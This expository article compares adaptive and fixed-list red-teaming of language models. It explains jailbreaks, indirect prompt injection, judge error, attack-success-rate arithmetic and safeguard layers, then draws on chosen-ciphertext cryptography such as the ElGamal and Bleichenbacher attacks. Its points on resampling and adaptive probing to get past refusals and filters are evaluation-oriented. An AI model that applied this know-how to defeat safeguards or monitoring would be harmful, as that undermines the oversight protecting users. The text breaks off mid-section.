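# Adaptive versus Fixed-Query Red-Teaming of Language Models

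## Safeguards, jailbreaks and attack success rates

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses before malicious users do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as a structured testing effort that looks for flaws, often by adversarial methods. In a fixed-list attack, testers write a list of prompts in advance, send them all and count the bad answers. Such a list, together with a set scoring method, is a fixed benchmark. In an adaptive attack, testers send one prompt, read the answer and use it to choose the next prompt. Anyone who misuses a real product can work adaptively, yet many published safety scores come from fixed lists. How far do those scores understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve, and can the difference be measured?

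### What the attacker faces

A language model's weights are the learned numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and the developer decides who may hold them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of arrangements, starting with models that no outsider can use. Next come models that people reach through a single application, such as a phone chatbot, then models behind an API (an interface through which a customer's own software sends requests), and further along, open-weight models that anyone can download. In what follows, a deployed model is one that people reach through an app or an API while its weights stay hidden. The definition excludes open-weight models because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, without needing cleverly worded prompts.

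An attacker on a deployed model has only queries to work with, each consisting of an input and the system's answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes services that return only finished text from those that also return the model's numerical scores for the possible next pieces of text. An attacker can learn much more from a hundred queries to the second kind of service than from a hundred to the first. NIST's list of possible defences includes withholding these scores and capping the number of queries a user may send.

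Safeguards are meant to stop an attacker from getting a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a note on the company's preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, lists three layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run around it, and offline detection.

Refusal training comes after the model has learned from a large body of text. People rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly, which for a dangerous request should be a refusal. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they need specific examples of failure to train against. A model may therefore be strongest against well-known attacks, which are also the easiest to include in a fixed list of test queries.

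Filters are classifiers separate from the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. If the model fails on one attack in ten and the filter misses one in ten, one in a hundred will get through only if the two fail independently. NIST warns that a detection system's failures may be correlated with those of the model it monitors.

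Account monitoring targets the user more than the individual message. The provider keeps logs, looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, and can restrict or ban the user. OpenAI also has its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly distinguishes system safeguards, which block harmful behaviour for someone who already has access, from access safeguards, which deny the person access. Monitoring is directly relevant to adaptive attacks because each query an attacker makes while searching for a successful attack gives the provider another chance to notice them.

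Few tests cover all of a product's safeguards at once. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) directly on the main model, without the classifiers that guard the product. A successful attack in these tests defeats only one layer of protection, so the results overstate what an ordinary user could get from the finished product, though they may understate other things.

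### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and judges

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards exist to block. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, puts this formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request P, which the model would normally refuse, and applies some transformation T to it. The transformation might be a translation, a change of format or a fictional frame. The model M receives T(P) and returns the answer R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if

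Judge(R, P) = true,

that is, if the answer fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares R with P and never sees T(P), because the transformation may have altered the request past recognition.

As written, T takes only the request as input. This suits a fixed list, where the tester can compute every T(P) before the model answers anything. For an adaptive attacker, T needs more inputs because the third prompt, for example, depends on the request, the first two prompts, and the model's answers to them.

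Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though it often uses the same techniques. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. Nasr and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, and a prompt injection when a third party works against the user. (NIST and OpenAI also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the user tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application, but the term here covers only the hidden, indirect kind.) A jailbreaker reads every reply and can adapt to it, but someone who plants an instruction in a web page may never see what the model did with it, and so may have little to adapt to.

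Both kinds of test need a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Large test suites mostly use models. For example, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, uses fixed sets of prompts, one of 100 and another of 321, and has a language model score the answers for harmfulness.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any answer that does not explicitly refuse, others require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. Many answers fall between these definitions, such as one that opens with a refusal and then supplies half of what the user asked for. To handle such cases, the MLCommons suite scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable,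 and again from 0 to 2 on how far it would help someone carry out the act. For most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation, so an answer that condemns the act but then gives working instructions still counts as a success for the attacker.

Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of attempts that succeed, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The success rate that the judge reports will on average be

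tα + f(1 − α).

If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a judge that correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags one in twenty of the other 990 will report about 59 successes, a rate of about 6% when the true rate is 1%. When real successes are rare, as they are on a well-defended model, false positives can make up most of the reported successes.

### Attack success rates and their denominators

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, or ASR:

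ASR = successes ÷ attempts.

Attack success rates can be hard to compare because their denominators differ. Maple and colleagues divide the number of violating answers by the number of answers evaluated. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that in the jailbreaking literature, the rate is usually the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded. The two figures can differ widely if the attacker makes several attempts at each request.

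Suppose a tester has ten harmful requests and makes ten attempts at each, on two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successful attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Requests with at least one success | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ASR per attempt | 10% | 10% |
| ASR per request | 70% | 10% |

The two models look equally safe when success is measured per attempt. But all ten successful attempts on Model B were for a single request, and none of the attempts on the other nine requests worked. On Model A, an attacker who keeps trying gets most of what he wants. A provider who wants to know how much harmful text its service gives out under attack should measure success per attempt, while someone worried about one determined person with one dangerous aim should measure it per request.

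The link between the two figures is simple if every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.1 and K = 10, this comes to about 65%, roughly Model A's result. Independence is a fair assumption when the attacker just resends the same prompt, because models usually sample their words with some randomness, so a prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Even with p at only 0.02, at least one of a hundred repeats succeeds about 87% of the time.

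The attacker in that calculation sends the same prompt a hundred times without adapting it, and need not read any reply until the end. So if a benchmark that allows one attempt per request reports 2%, and a red team with a hundred attempts per request reports 87%, the number of attempts could explain the whole difference. Measuring how much an attacker gains from reading the replies requires giving the benchmark and the red team the same query budget, which is the number of queries an attacker may send for one request.

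Some publishers report scores that cover a set number of attempts. For its adaptive attackers, OpenAI reports a defender's success rate, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of getting unsafe help, the model would pass 98% of the time at n = 1 and about 13% of the time at n = 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise charts the share of prompt injections that succeed within ten attempts. Such figures are hard to compare with a per-attempt score unless the number of attempts is stated with them.

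An attempt can also include several queries. The MLCommons suite sends one prompt and scores one answer, so each attempt is one query. In an eight-turn conversation, the tester uses eight queries in one attempt. One success in ten such conversations is an ASR of 10% per attempt, or 1.25% per query.

More attempts also give a faulty judge more chances to err. Suppose a model never complies and the judge wrongly marks one in twenty failed attempts as successful. If those errors are independent, ten attempts per request will produce at least one false success on about 40% of requests. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge before they attribute a persistent attacker's high score to persistence.

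The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the choice of requests, because an attack can be counted as successful when the model would have answered the request anyway. To check for this, Maple and colleagues first send every request in plain form, and they interpret the ASR alongside the rate of unsafe answers to those plain requests.

### The secret word

As a harmless example, suppose a chatbot holds a secret word, "walnut", and has instructions never to reveal it. Ada writes a hundred questions in advance, sends them all, and reads the replies only after the last one arrives. Ben also gets a hundred questions, but he reads each reply before writing the next question. If Ada doesn't find the word, what can we infer about Ben's chances?

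Whether Ben gains anything by choosing his questions as he goes depends on the bot's replies. If the bot answers every question with the same stock sentence, he learns nothing and might as well have written his list the evening before, as Ada did. But if the bot refuses to name the word and will still discuss whether it is something to eat, he can use the first reply to choose his second question. Ada had to spread her hundred questions across foods, tools and animals, so most of them were wasted.

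Ada may also have failed because of the particular list she used. Another fixed list of a hundred questions might have worked. If Ben gets the word, it may be because he read the replies, or simply because he asks better questions than Ada does. To find out whether reading the replies helps, one would have to compare the best that anyone could do with Ben's method against the best possible list of the same length. Ben's method can't do worse in that comparison, since he is free to ignore the replies and send a list. The interesting question is whether it does much better, and Ada's result alone isn't enough to answer it.

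Ada may also have done better than her score suggests. If one reply revealed that the word has six letters and another that it names something that grows on trees, she could make a decent guess by reading back over her hundred replies. A benchmark that scores each reply separately would count both as harmless and record no success.

Everyone agrees on what it would mean to extract the secret from the bot. With a real language model, "extract" may refer to getting help with a dangerous task, text from the training data, hidden instructions or facts about the model itself, and a model that resists one kind of extraction well may resist another badly. Cryptographers met the puzzle about Ada and Ben decades ago in decryption services, where an attacker may submit scrambled messages of his own choosing and study what comes back. They responded with formal definitions of security rather than a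 longer list of test messages. As Nasr and colleagues note, these definitions typically cover every possible attacker within a stated limit on computing power.

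## Chosen-ciphertext attacks, with and without a cut-off

Those decryption services are part of public-key encryption. Bob publishes one key, which anyone can use to turn a message (the plaintext) into a scrambled version (the ciphertext), and keeps a private key that turns ciphertexts back into plaintexts. Strangers can then send him secret messages without arranging anything beforehand, but his computer will try to decrypt whatever they send, including ciphertexts that an attacker has built only to see what comes back.

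Shoup, in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, observes that security engineers often think of encryption as a "secure envelope" that only the addressee can open. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker gets the addressee to open other envelopes and tries to learn from them what is in the target envelope.

### The indistinguishability game

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the encryption scheme honestly. In the version that Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, use, it goes like this:

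1. The challenger generates a public key and a private key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two different messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext. This ciphertext is the challenge.
4. The attacker says which of the two messages it contains.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is his distance from that:

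advantage = |Pr[correct] − 1/2|.

An attacker's advantage is |Pr[correct] − 1/2|, so one who is right three times in four has an advantage of 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. The definition uses the absolute value because an attacker who is wrong three times in four is just as dangerous, as he can reverse his answers. (Bellare and colleagues use 2·Pr[correct] − 1, which has a maximum of 1, so their figures are twice as large.) A scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

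The game deliberately gives the attacker an easy task. He chooses two messages and has only to tell which one was encrypted. If he can't distinguish an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "nay", then the ciphertext gives him no usable information about its contents beyond their length. To meet this standard, encryption has to involve some randomness. If a message always produced the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt m₀ and m₁ with the public key and see which result matched the challenge.

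### When the decryption oracle is open

In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the attacker has only the public key, so he can encrypt any plaintext he likes. A chosen-ciphertext attack also gives him a decryption oracle, which takes a ciphertext and returns its plaintext. The standard definitions differ only in when he can use that oracle. The table also includes the fixed-list attack for comparison.

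| Attack | Oracle before the challenge | Oracle after the challenge | What a query may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | closed | closed | no decryption queries |
| Fixed list | open | closed | the public key only |
| CCA1 (lunchtime) | open | closed | earlier answers |
| CCA2 (fully adaptive) | open | open, except for the challenge itself | earlier answers and the challenge |

Naor and Yung formally defined CCA1 in their 1990 paper *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*. It is nicknamed the "lunchtime attack" after a story about someone who uses the decryption machine while everyone else is at lunch, hoping to learn something that will help him read later messages.

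Rackoff and Simon (1992) removed the cut-off in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*. They saw no reason why a real attacker should have to finish gathering information before discovering which message he wants. The attacker still can't submit the challenge ciphertext itself for decryption, because no scheme could be secure if he could.

The cut-off seems to reflect the limits of proof techniques in 1990 more than anything known about attackers. Naor and Yung's scheme encrypts each message under two keys and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. A security proof for such a scheme must simulate the decryption oracle's answers without full knowledge of the private keys. *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Phan and Pointcheval, 2004) explains that Naor and Yung could do this correctly only until the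 challenge appeared, so they restricted the attack to that period.

CCA1 is still worth having because it rules out attacks that recover the private key from decryptions, as Libert points out in *Leveraging Small Message Spaces for CCA1 Security in Additively Homomorphic and BGN-type Encryption*. Anyone who could recover the key during a lunchtime attack could read every later message, and would win the game. A lunchtime attack therefore tests what an attacker can learn before he sees the target and use afterwards, while CCA2 also covers what he can learn about the target once he has seen it.

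A lunchtime attack (CCA1) is adaptive in the same sense as Ben's questioning of the chatbot, because Naor and Yung's definition lets the attacker use every earlier answer when he chooses his next ciphertext. Cryptographers nevertheless often call CCA1 "non-adaptive", and *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025), for example, reserves "adaptive" for CCA2. As Bellare and colleagues explain, "non-adaptive" here means only that the queries cannot depend on the challenge, because the attacker makes them before seeing it.

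An attacker who must fix every query in advance is weaker still. Suppose a decryption service has two hidden commands, one that returns a long random password and one that returns the private key to anyone who supplies that password. A lunchtime attacker can get the key in two queries by requesting the password and then submitting it, while a fixed-list attacker has to guess the password and would almost certainly miss it even with a billion guesses.

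### ElGamal and the doubled ciphertext

ElGamal encryption, which dates from 1984, shows how much an attacker can gain from one query made after receiving the challenge. Schäge gives the general scheme in *New Limits of Provable Security and Applications to ElGamal Encryption*, but small numbers are enough to illustrate it. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Let p = 23, with a public base g = 5.

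- To make his keys, Bob picks a secret x = 6 and publishes h = gˣ = 5⁶ = 8.
- To send Bob the message 7, Alice picks a random number r = 3. She computes gʳ = 5³ = 10 and a mask hʳ = 8³ = 6, and multiplies the message by the mask: 7 × 6 = 42 = 19. The ciphertext is (10, 19).
- To decrypt, Bob raises the 10 to the power of his secret. This gives him Alice's mask, because (gʳ)ˣ = (gˣ)ʳ = hʳ, and indeed 10⁶ = 6. Dividing 19 by 6 modulo 23 gives 7.

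Suppose an attacker plays the game with m₀ = 7 and m₁ = 9 and receives the challenge (10, 19). He may not submit (10, 19), so he doubles the second part, getting 38 = 15 (mod 23), and submits (10, 15). The oracle removes the same mask of 6 and returns 14. Half of 14 is 7, so the challenge contained m₀. If it had contained m₁, the oracle would have returned 18. The attacker wins every time, with the maximum advantage of 0.5. *Probabilistic annotations for protocol models* (2021) gives the general form of the attack, which multiplies the second part by any number other than 1.

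Bob can't protect himself by refusing ciphertexts that look like the challenge. The attacker can use the public key to encrypt the number 1 himself, which gives (2, 18) if he uses 2 as the randomness. Multiplying the challenge, (10, 15), by this ciphertext part by part gives (20, 17), which also decrypts to 14 but shares neither part with the challenge. Schäge notes that in a full-size system, nobody can recognise the original ciphertext in a copy disguised like this.

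The attack works only if the oracle is open after the challenge, because the attacker makes his query out of the numbers 10 and 19, which he learns only after the challenger has picked r and encrypted a message. The attack is a single query, so it doesn't depend on any earlier answer. People use "adaptive" to describe both the freedom to see the target before writing a query and the freedom to base a query on earlier answers, but an attacker can have either one without the other.

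A lunchtime attacker can instead submit any first part he likes, followed by a 1, and work out the matching mask from the oracle's answer. The toy version has only 22 possible first parts, so he can collect every mask by sending (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on up to (22, 1). The answer to (10, 1) is 4, which is 1 divided by the mask. When the challenge (10, 19) arrives after lunch, he computes 19 × 4 = 76, which is 7 modulo 23. Even a list of queries fixed in advance therefore breaks the toy version. A real system has about 2²⁵⁶ possible first parts, and a billion such queries would cover roughly one in 2²²⁶ of them, so the attacker would almost certainly have to work out the challenge's mask from the masks of other first parts.

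The toy example has another flaw besides its size. Schäge's description calls for a group with a prime number of elements, but the numbers from 1 to 22 form a group of 22. Bob's public value 8 is a perfect square modulo 23, since 10² = 100 ≡ 8, so every mask is a square too. The second part of a ciphertext is then a square exactly when the message is. Because 9 is a square and 7 isn't, the attacker could have used the challenge alone to tell them apart, without an oracle. Using only the 11 squares removes this leak. In large enough groups of prime size, ElGamal is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption that nobody given gᵃ and gᵇ can feasibly tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group.

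Whether full-size ElGamal withstands a lunchtime (CCA1) attack has been an open question for decades. Lipmaa (2011), in *On the CCA1-Security of Elgamal and Damgård's Elgamal*, showed that ElGamal's CCA1 security is equivalent to an assumption tailored to it, which Schäge regards as close to restating the problem. Libert also reports proofs in idealised models, such as one where the attacker may combine group elements but can't exploit how a computer represents them. A proof from ordinary assumptions would be more convincing, but Schäge has shown that a very wide class of such proofs cannot exist.

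To prove a scheme secure, cryptographers normally show that any successful attacker could be used to solve a problem they believe to be hard. The procedure that uses the attacker, called a reduction, has to act as the challenger, which means answering the attacker's decryption queries and then issuing a challenge. In his argument, Schäge takes the challenge, disguises it much as (20, 17) disguised (10, 15), rewinds the reduction to an earlier point and submits the disguised version as an ordinary query. The reduction can't detect the disguise, so it decrypts the query. Removing the disguise then gives the answer to the challenge without a real attacker. A working reduction would therefore solve the supposedly hard problem by itself.

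The result covers reductions that treat the attacker as a black box and rely on an assumption allowing fewer oracle calls than the attack does. It limits what these reductions can prove but doesn't provide a way to attack ElGamal. ElGamal meets CPA under a reasonable assumption and fails CCA2, but whether it meets CCA1 is unsettled.

More recently, Schäge and Vorstermans (2025), in *New Limits for Homomorphic Encryption*, consider a weaker oracle. The attacker submits a ciphertext and a guess at its plaintext, and the oracle returns only whether they match. They show that ElGamal and similar schemes still fail when this oracle stays open after the challenge. In the toy example, the attacker could win by asking whether (10, 15) decrypts to 14. They again rule out a wide class of security proofs for the case where the oracle closes before the challenge.

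### How much the cut-off can hide

Bellare and colleagues built a scheme to show that CCA1 is a weaker standard than CCA2. They proved that if any CCA1-secure scheme exists, then there is also one that is CCA1-secure but not CCA2-secure. ElGamal can't be used to show this because nobody knows whether it is CCA1-secure.

Their simplest construction uses a CCA1-secure scheme twice. To send a string of bits x, the sender encrypts both x and its complement, which is x with every bit flipped. For example, the complement of 0110 is 1001. The ciphertext consists of the two encryptions side by side, and the receiver decrypts the left half and ignores the right. A lunchtime attacker gains no advantage over attacking the original scheme, because he gets only answers that the original scheme's oracle would have given, and the challenge is just a pair of ciphertexts from that scheme. But an attacker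 who can still query the oracle after seeing the challenge can swap its two halves, submit the result, receive the complement of x, and flip the bits to recover x.

(He could also leave the left half alone and replace the right half with junk. Bellare and colleagues use the swap because it proves something stronger: even with no oracle, an attacker can turn a ciphertext of x into a ciphertext of its complement without learning x.)

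In this scheme, the best attacker's advantage jumps from negligible to the maximum when the cut-off is removed. A proof of CCA1 security therefore sets no upper limit on what a fully adaptive attacker might achieve. Bellare and colleagues designed this scheme to fail, so it doesn't show that most CCA1-secure schemes are this fragile.

Homomorphic schemes are a less contrived example, because the feature that makes them useful also prevents them from ever meeting CCA2. They let anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, for instance to add up encrypted votes. An attacker can therefore add 1 to the contents of the challenge and ask for the decryption of the result. Such a scheme may still meet CCA1. Libert proved this, using only the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, for a version of ElGamal devised by Damgård, in which ciphertexts have an extra component and the receiver rejects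 anything that doesn't decrypt to a small whole number.

Phan and Pointcheval looked more closely by counting queries. One might expect a query after the challenge to be worth more than one before it, since the attacker can aim it at his target. They found that neither kind can replace the other. For any numbers i and j, they constructed a scheme with three properties (assuming that CCA2-secure schemes exist in the first place):

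- It resists attackers with i queries before the challenge and any feasible number after it.
- It resists attackers with any feasible number before and j after.
- It falls to an attacker with i + 1 before and j + 1 after.

To break the scheme, the attacker must complete two chains of queries, in which each answer supplies the next query. The first chain, before the challenge, starts from a published value and ends in a special message, which the attacker must submit as m₀ or m₁. The second, after the challenge, starts from the challenge ciphertext and ends in a code that makes the oracle reveal whether that ciphertext encrypts the special message. If the attacker runs out of queries on either chain, progress on the other is useless. An evaluator who tested this scheme with i queries before the challenge and a million after it would find nothing wrong, even though one more query before the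 challenge would have broken it.

### One bit per query

These definitions mostly assume an oracle that returns whole plaintexts. Real systems seldom offer one, so people often considered chosen-ciphertext weaknesses theoretical. In 1998, Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* that a much smaller leak was enough to decrypt RSA-encrypted messages.

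Plain RSA has a weakness much like ElGamal's. Anyone can alter a ciphertext so that the hidden number is multiplied by a factor s of their choice. In practice, software pads the message into a block with a fixed format before encrypting it. Under the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, the block begins with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and then the message. A block that fits this pattern is valid.

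SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing web connections, used this padding. The browser picked a secret for the session, padded and encrypted it, and sent it to the server. If the decrypted block was invalid, the server returned an error and closed the connection; otherwise it continued. An attacker who had recorded somebody else's encrypted secret could send altered versions of it to the server and watch how it responded. He could never complete the connection, because the last step required knowing the secret inside the altered block, but by then he had already learned the one bit he needed, whether the block was valid.

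A "valid" answer is informative because the first two bytes are fixed. If the original number is m and the attacker multiplied it by s, the remainder of m·s modulo the public number n must lie between 2B and 3B, where B is the value of a one in the second byte's place. The values of m that satisfy this fall into a set of narrow intervals. Another valid answer with a different s gives another set, and m must lie where the two overlap. Before long only one interval is left, and the attacker keeps shrinking it until it contains only m.

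Earlier answers make the attacker's later queries far more likely to succeed. For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher's cautious estimates imply that a randomly chosen multiplier produces a valid block about once in 364,000 tries. The attacker needs about three such successes, or around 1.1 million queries, to narrow m to a single interval. He can then use what he knows about m to pick multipliers that succeed about once in 11 tries, and each success cuts the interval roughly in half. Recovering m takes about a thousand halvings, which require only about 11,000 queries, or 1% of the total.

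Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would need about 2²⁰ queries, a little over a million. In his experiments with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it needed between 300,000 and 2 million. He ran it against his own imitation of a server, so these figures describe the method rather than any particular product.

This is much closer to CCA2 than to a lunchtime attack, since the attacker builds his queries from the ciphertext he wants to read. It also helps explain why the CCA2 oracle decrypts everything except the challenge. Bellare and colleagues admit that this rule seems artificial if taken literally, but say that session-key exchange protocols create such a situation in effect. An SSL server would process any ciphertext a stranger sent, but would never directly return the secret inside.

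The natural repair is to stop telling the attacker whether the block was valid, but this proved difficult. Bleichenbacher reports that Hal Finney checked three SSL servers. One verified only the padding format. Another made further checks but sent different error messages depending on which check had failed, so it still revealed whether the padding was valid. Only the third checked everything and leaked nothing through its messages. Even a system that sends identical messages may still leak this information through timing. If it verifies a signature only when the padding is valid, the attacker can tell whether the padding was valid from how long the reply takes.

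In TLS, the protocol that replaced SSL, the server is supposed to hide the failure. When a block is invalid, it makes up a random secret and continues as if the block were valid. The connection then fails at the last step, just as it would if the block had been valid and the attacker didn't know its contents.

Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message's integrity immediately after decryption, and using padding that prevents anyone from producing a valid ciphertext without already knowing the plaintext. Version 2 of the padding standard adopted such a scheme, called OAEP. Even OAEP needs careful programming, because if the software reveals which stage of decryption failed, an attacker can exploit that information with far fewer queries than the original attack needed.

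Hiding the failure depended on every programmer getting the details right. In 2018, twenty years after the original attack, researchers found that many servers were still open to slight variations of it, and more vulnerable software was found in 2023. *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains that TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, instead drops RSA key exchange, so the browser no longer sends an RSA-encrypted secret that an attacker could record and alter.

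## When choosing queries adaptively helps

Choosing queries adaptively can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether earlier answers help the attacker choose later queries. Bleichenbacher's attack used earlier answers this way, while the attack on ElGamal didn't need them.

### Strategies as trees

We can draw any adaptive strategy as a tree. The root is the first query, and each answer the oracle might give is a branch leading to the query the attacker would send next. With a budget of q queries, the tree has q levels of queries. Each attack follows one path from the root to a leaf, where the attacker reports what they found.

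A fixed list is a tree that ignores the answers: all the queries on a given level are the same. As with Ben and Ada, the best tree therefore does at least as well as the best list with the same budget. Maurer and Pietrzak (2004), in *Composition of Random Systems*, write this down for an attacker who has to tell two systems F and G apart with k queries. They call the best adaptive advantage Δₖ(F, G) and the best advantage with all k queries fixed beforehand δₖ(F, G), so that

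δₖ(F, G) ≤ Δₖ(F, G).

The gain from adaptivity is this kind of difference, but between success rates instead of advantages. It is the highest success rate any adaptive attacker could achieve minus the highest that any fixed list of queries could achieve. With a budget of one query, the gain is always zero, because the attacker has no earlier response to adapt to. Since both rates are maxima, a real red team that adapts poorly can still do worse than a well-chosen list.

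### A threshold and a password

Suppose an oracle holds a whole number from 1 to 1,024 and answers questions of the form "Is it higher than m?" An adaptive attacker first asks about 512, and either answer leaves 512 candidates. The attacker then keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range, halving the candidates each time. Ten queries always suffice, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

An attacker with a fixed list needs 1,023 queries to be equally sure. If he leaves out m = 700, every other question gets the same reply whether the number is 700 or 701, so he can't tell which it is. The same goes for any other m he omits.

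Now suppose the oracle holds one of 1,024 equally likely passwords and answers each guess with "right" or "wrong". An attacker who works through the passwords in any order reaches the right one after (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5 guesses on average. Adapting doesn't lower that average. His tree continues only after the answer "wrong", so it is a list of guesses he could have fixed in advance. Each wrong guess eliminates one password and leaves the rest equally likely, which gives him no reason to change the order.

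The contrast is just as sharp at a fixed budget. Give each attacker ten queries and let him name the secret at the end:

| Secret | Best fixed list | Best adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.1% | 100% |
| Password | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The 1.1% is 11/1,024 in each case. Ten comparisons fixed in advance divide the range into eleven intervals, and the attacker then has to guess blindly within one of them. Ten password guesses and a final blind guess cover eleven candidates.

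A "no" removes half the candidates for the threshold but only one for the password. Informative replies aren't enough to make adapting worthwhile, though. If the threshold oracle would also answer questions like "Is the third binary digit of (the number minus one) a 1?", a fixed list of ten, one per digit, would find the number. Each reply would still halve the candidates, but the best next question wouldn't depend on it. Adapting helps when the replies change which question is worth asking next and no available fixed list would work as well.

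A chatbot that gives every harmful request the same stock refusal is close to the password oracle, while one whose refusals vary with how close the attacker is to succeeding is closer to the threshold. To test how much the content of replies matters, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven language models while varying what the attacker could see. Attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer text alone. Adding the model's numerical scores for possible next pieces of text cut this to about a hundred, and showing its written-out reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Their adaptive attacks also needed far fewer queries than their fixed ones, but the two used different search methods, so adaptivity may not explain the whole difference.

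Their formula warrants more caution than their measurements. It states that reducing the chance of error to ε takes at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries when each reply leaks I bits. This bound fails for an oracle that reveals a one-bit secret without noise, where one query is enough but the formula gives a minimum of ten for ε = 1/1,024.

### How long a list has to be

A long enough list can replace any tree. Suppose the oracle has r possible answers to each query. The tree then has one query on its first level, r on its second, r² on its third and rᵍ⁻¹ on its last, where g = q is the depth. An attacker who writes down all of them has a list of

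1 + r + r² + … + r^(q−1) = (r^q − 1)/(r − 1)

queries. He sends the whole list and, once the answers are back, starts at the root and follows the path that the adaptive attacker would have taken. Everything that attacker would have learned is in his hands.

For ten queries with yes-or-no answers, the formula gives 1,023, the same number of fixed queries that the threshold needed. No yes-or-no oracle requires a longer fixed list to replace ten adaptive queries.

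The actual gain from adaptivity is often far from this limit. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, review the evidence from property testing, where an algorithm inspects a few places in a huge object to judge whether it has some property. For some properties, adaptivity doesn't help at all. For graphs stored as a full table of which points are joined, a fixed list of roughly q² queries can always replace q adaptive ones. But for graphs in which each point has only a few neighbours, an adaptive algorithm can test connectedness with a number of queries that doesn't grow with the graph, while a fixed list needs at least on the order of √n queries for n points. Where adaptive algorithms do better on yes-or-no functions, they often use some form of binary search, as in the threshold example.

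Canonne and Gur also study how much adaptivity an algorithm needs, measured in rounds, where a round is a batch of queries sent together. For each k within a wide range, they construct a property that takes only about k queries if the algorithm can react k times, but a number proportional to n if it can react only k − 1 times. The construction uses a chain of cells in which each holds the address of the next, and the answer depends on the last. A red team that sends its prompts in three daily batches can react only twice, so it could need far more prompts against a similar system that requires three reactions.

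The covering argument assumes that an answer doesn't depend on which other queries the attacker has sent. The simplest case is an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same query. Pietrzak (2006) treats systems this way in *Composition Implies Adaptive Security in Minicrypt*. The argument also holds when each answer uses fresh randomness, provided the list contains a separate query for every place in the tree. It can fail when the system remembers earlier queries. A chatbot that takes the earlier conversation into account may answer a query differently when it is sent as part of the list than when it is sent along a path in the tree, and a provider that suspends suspicious accounts may stop an attacker who sends 1,023 queries but not notice one who sends ten.

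With free text, r is also enormous. If a reply has 100 words and only ten words are plausible at each position, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies. The list that covers even two adaptive queries then has 10¹⁰⁰ + 1 entries, so the bound is not useful in practice.

The bound on how many fixed prompts can replace an adaptive attack becomes useful again when the attacker distinguishes only a few kinds of reply. Suppose an automated attack labels each reply "refused", "partly complied" or "complied" and chooses its next prompt from the labels alone. With r = 3 possible labels, a list of (3⁵ − 1)/2 = 121 prompts includes every prompt the attack could send in five queries. For ten queries, the list grows to 29,524. A tester could run the shorter list, but only if they knew in advance which prompt the attack would send after each sequence of labels. These figures don't apply to an attack that also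 responds to the wording of refusals.

### A key for two queries

When answers are long, two queries are enough to make the gap between adaptive and fixed querying almost unlimited. The standard setting for showing this is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key k to turn each input into an output that looks random. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* defines security by a game in which a tester queries either the keyed function or a truly random one. The keyed function is secure if no feasible tester has more than a negligible advantage in telling which it is querying. In the standard definition, the tester may choose each query based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive pseudorandom function only has to withstand testers who send all their queries at once.

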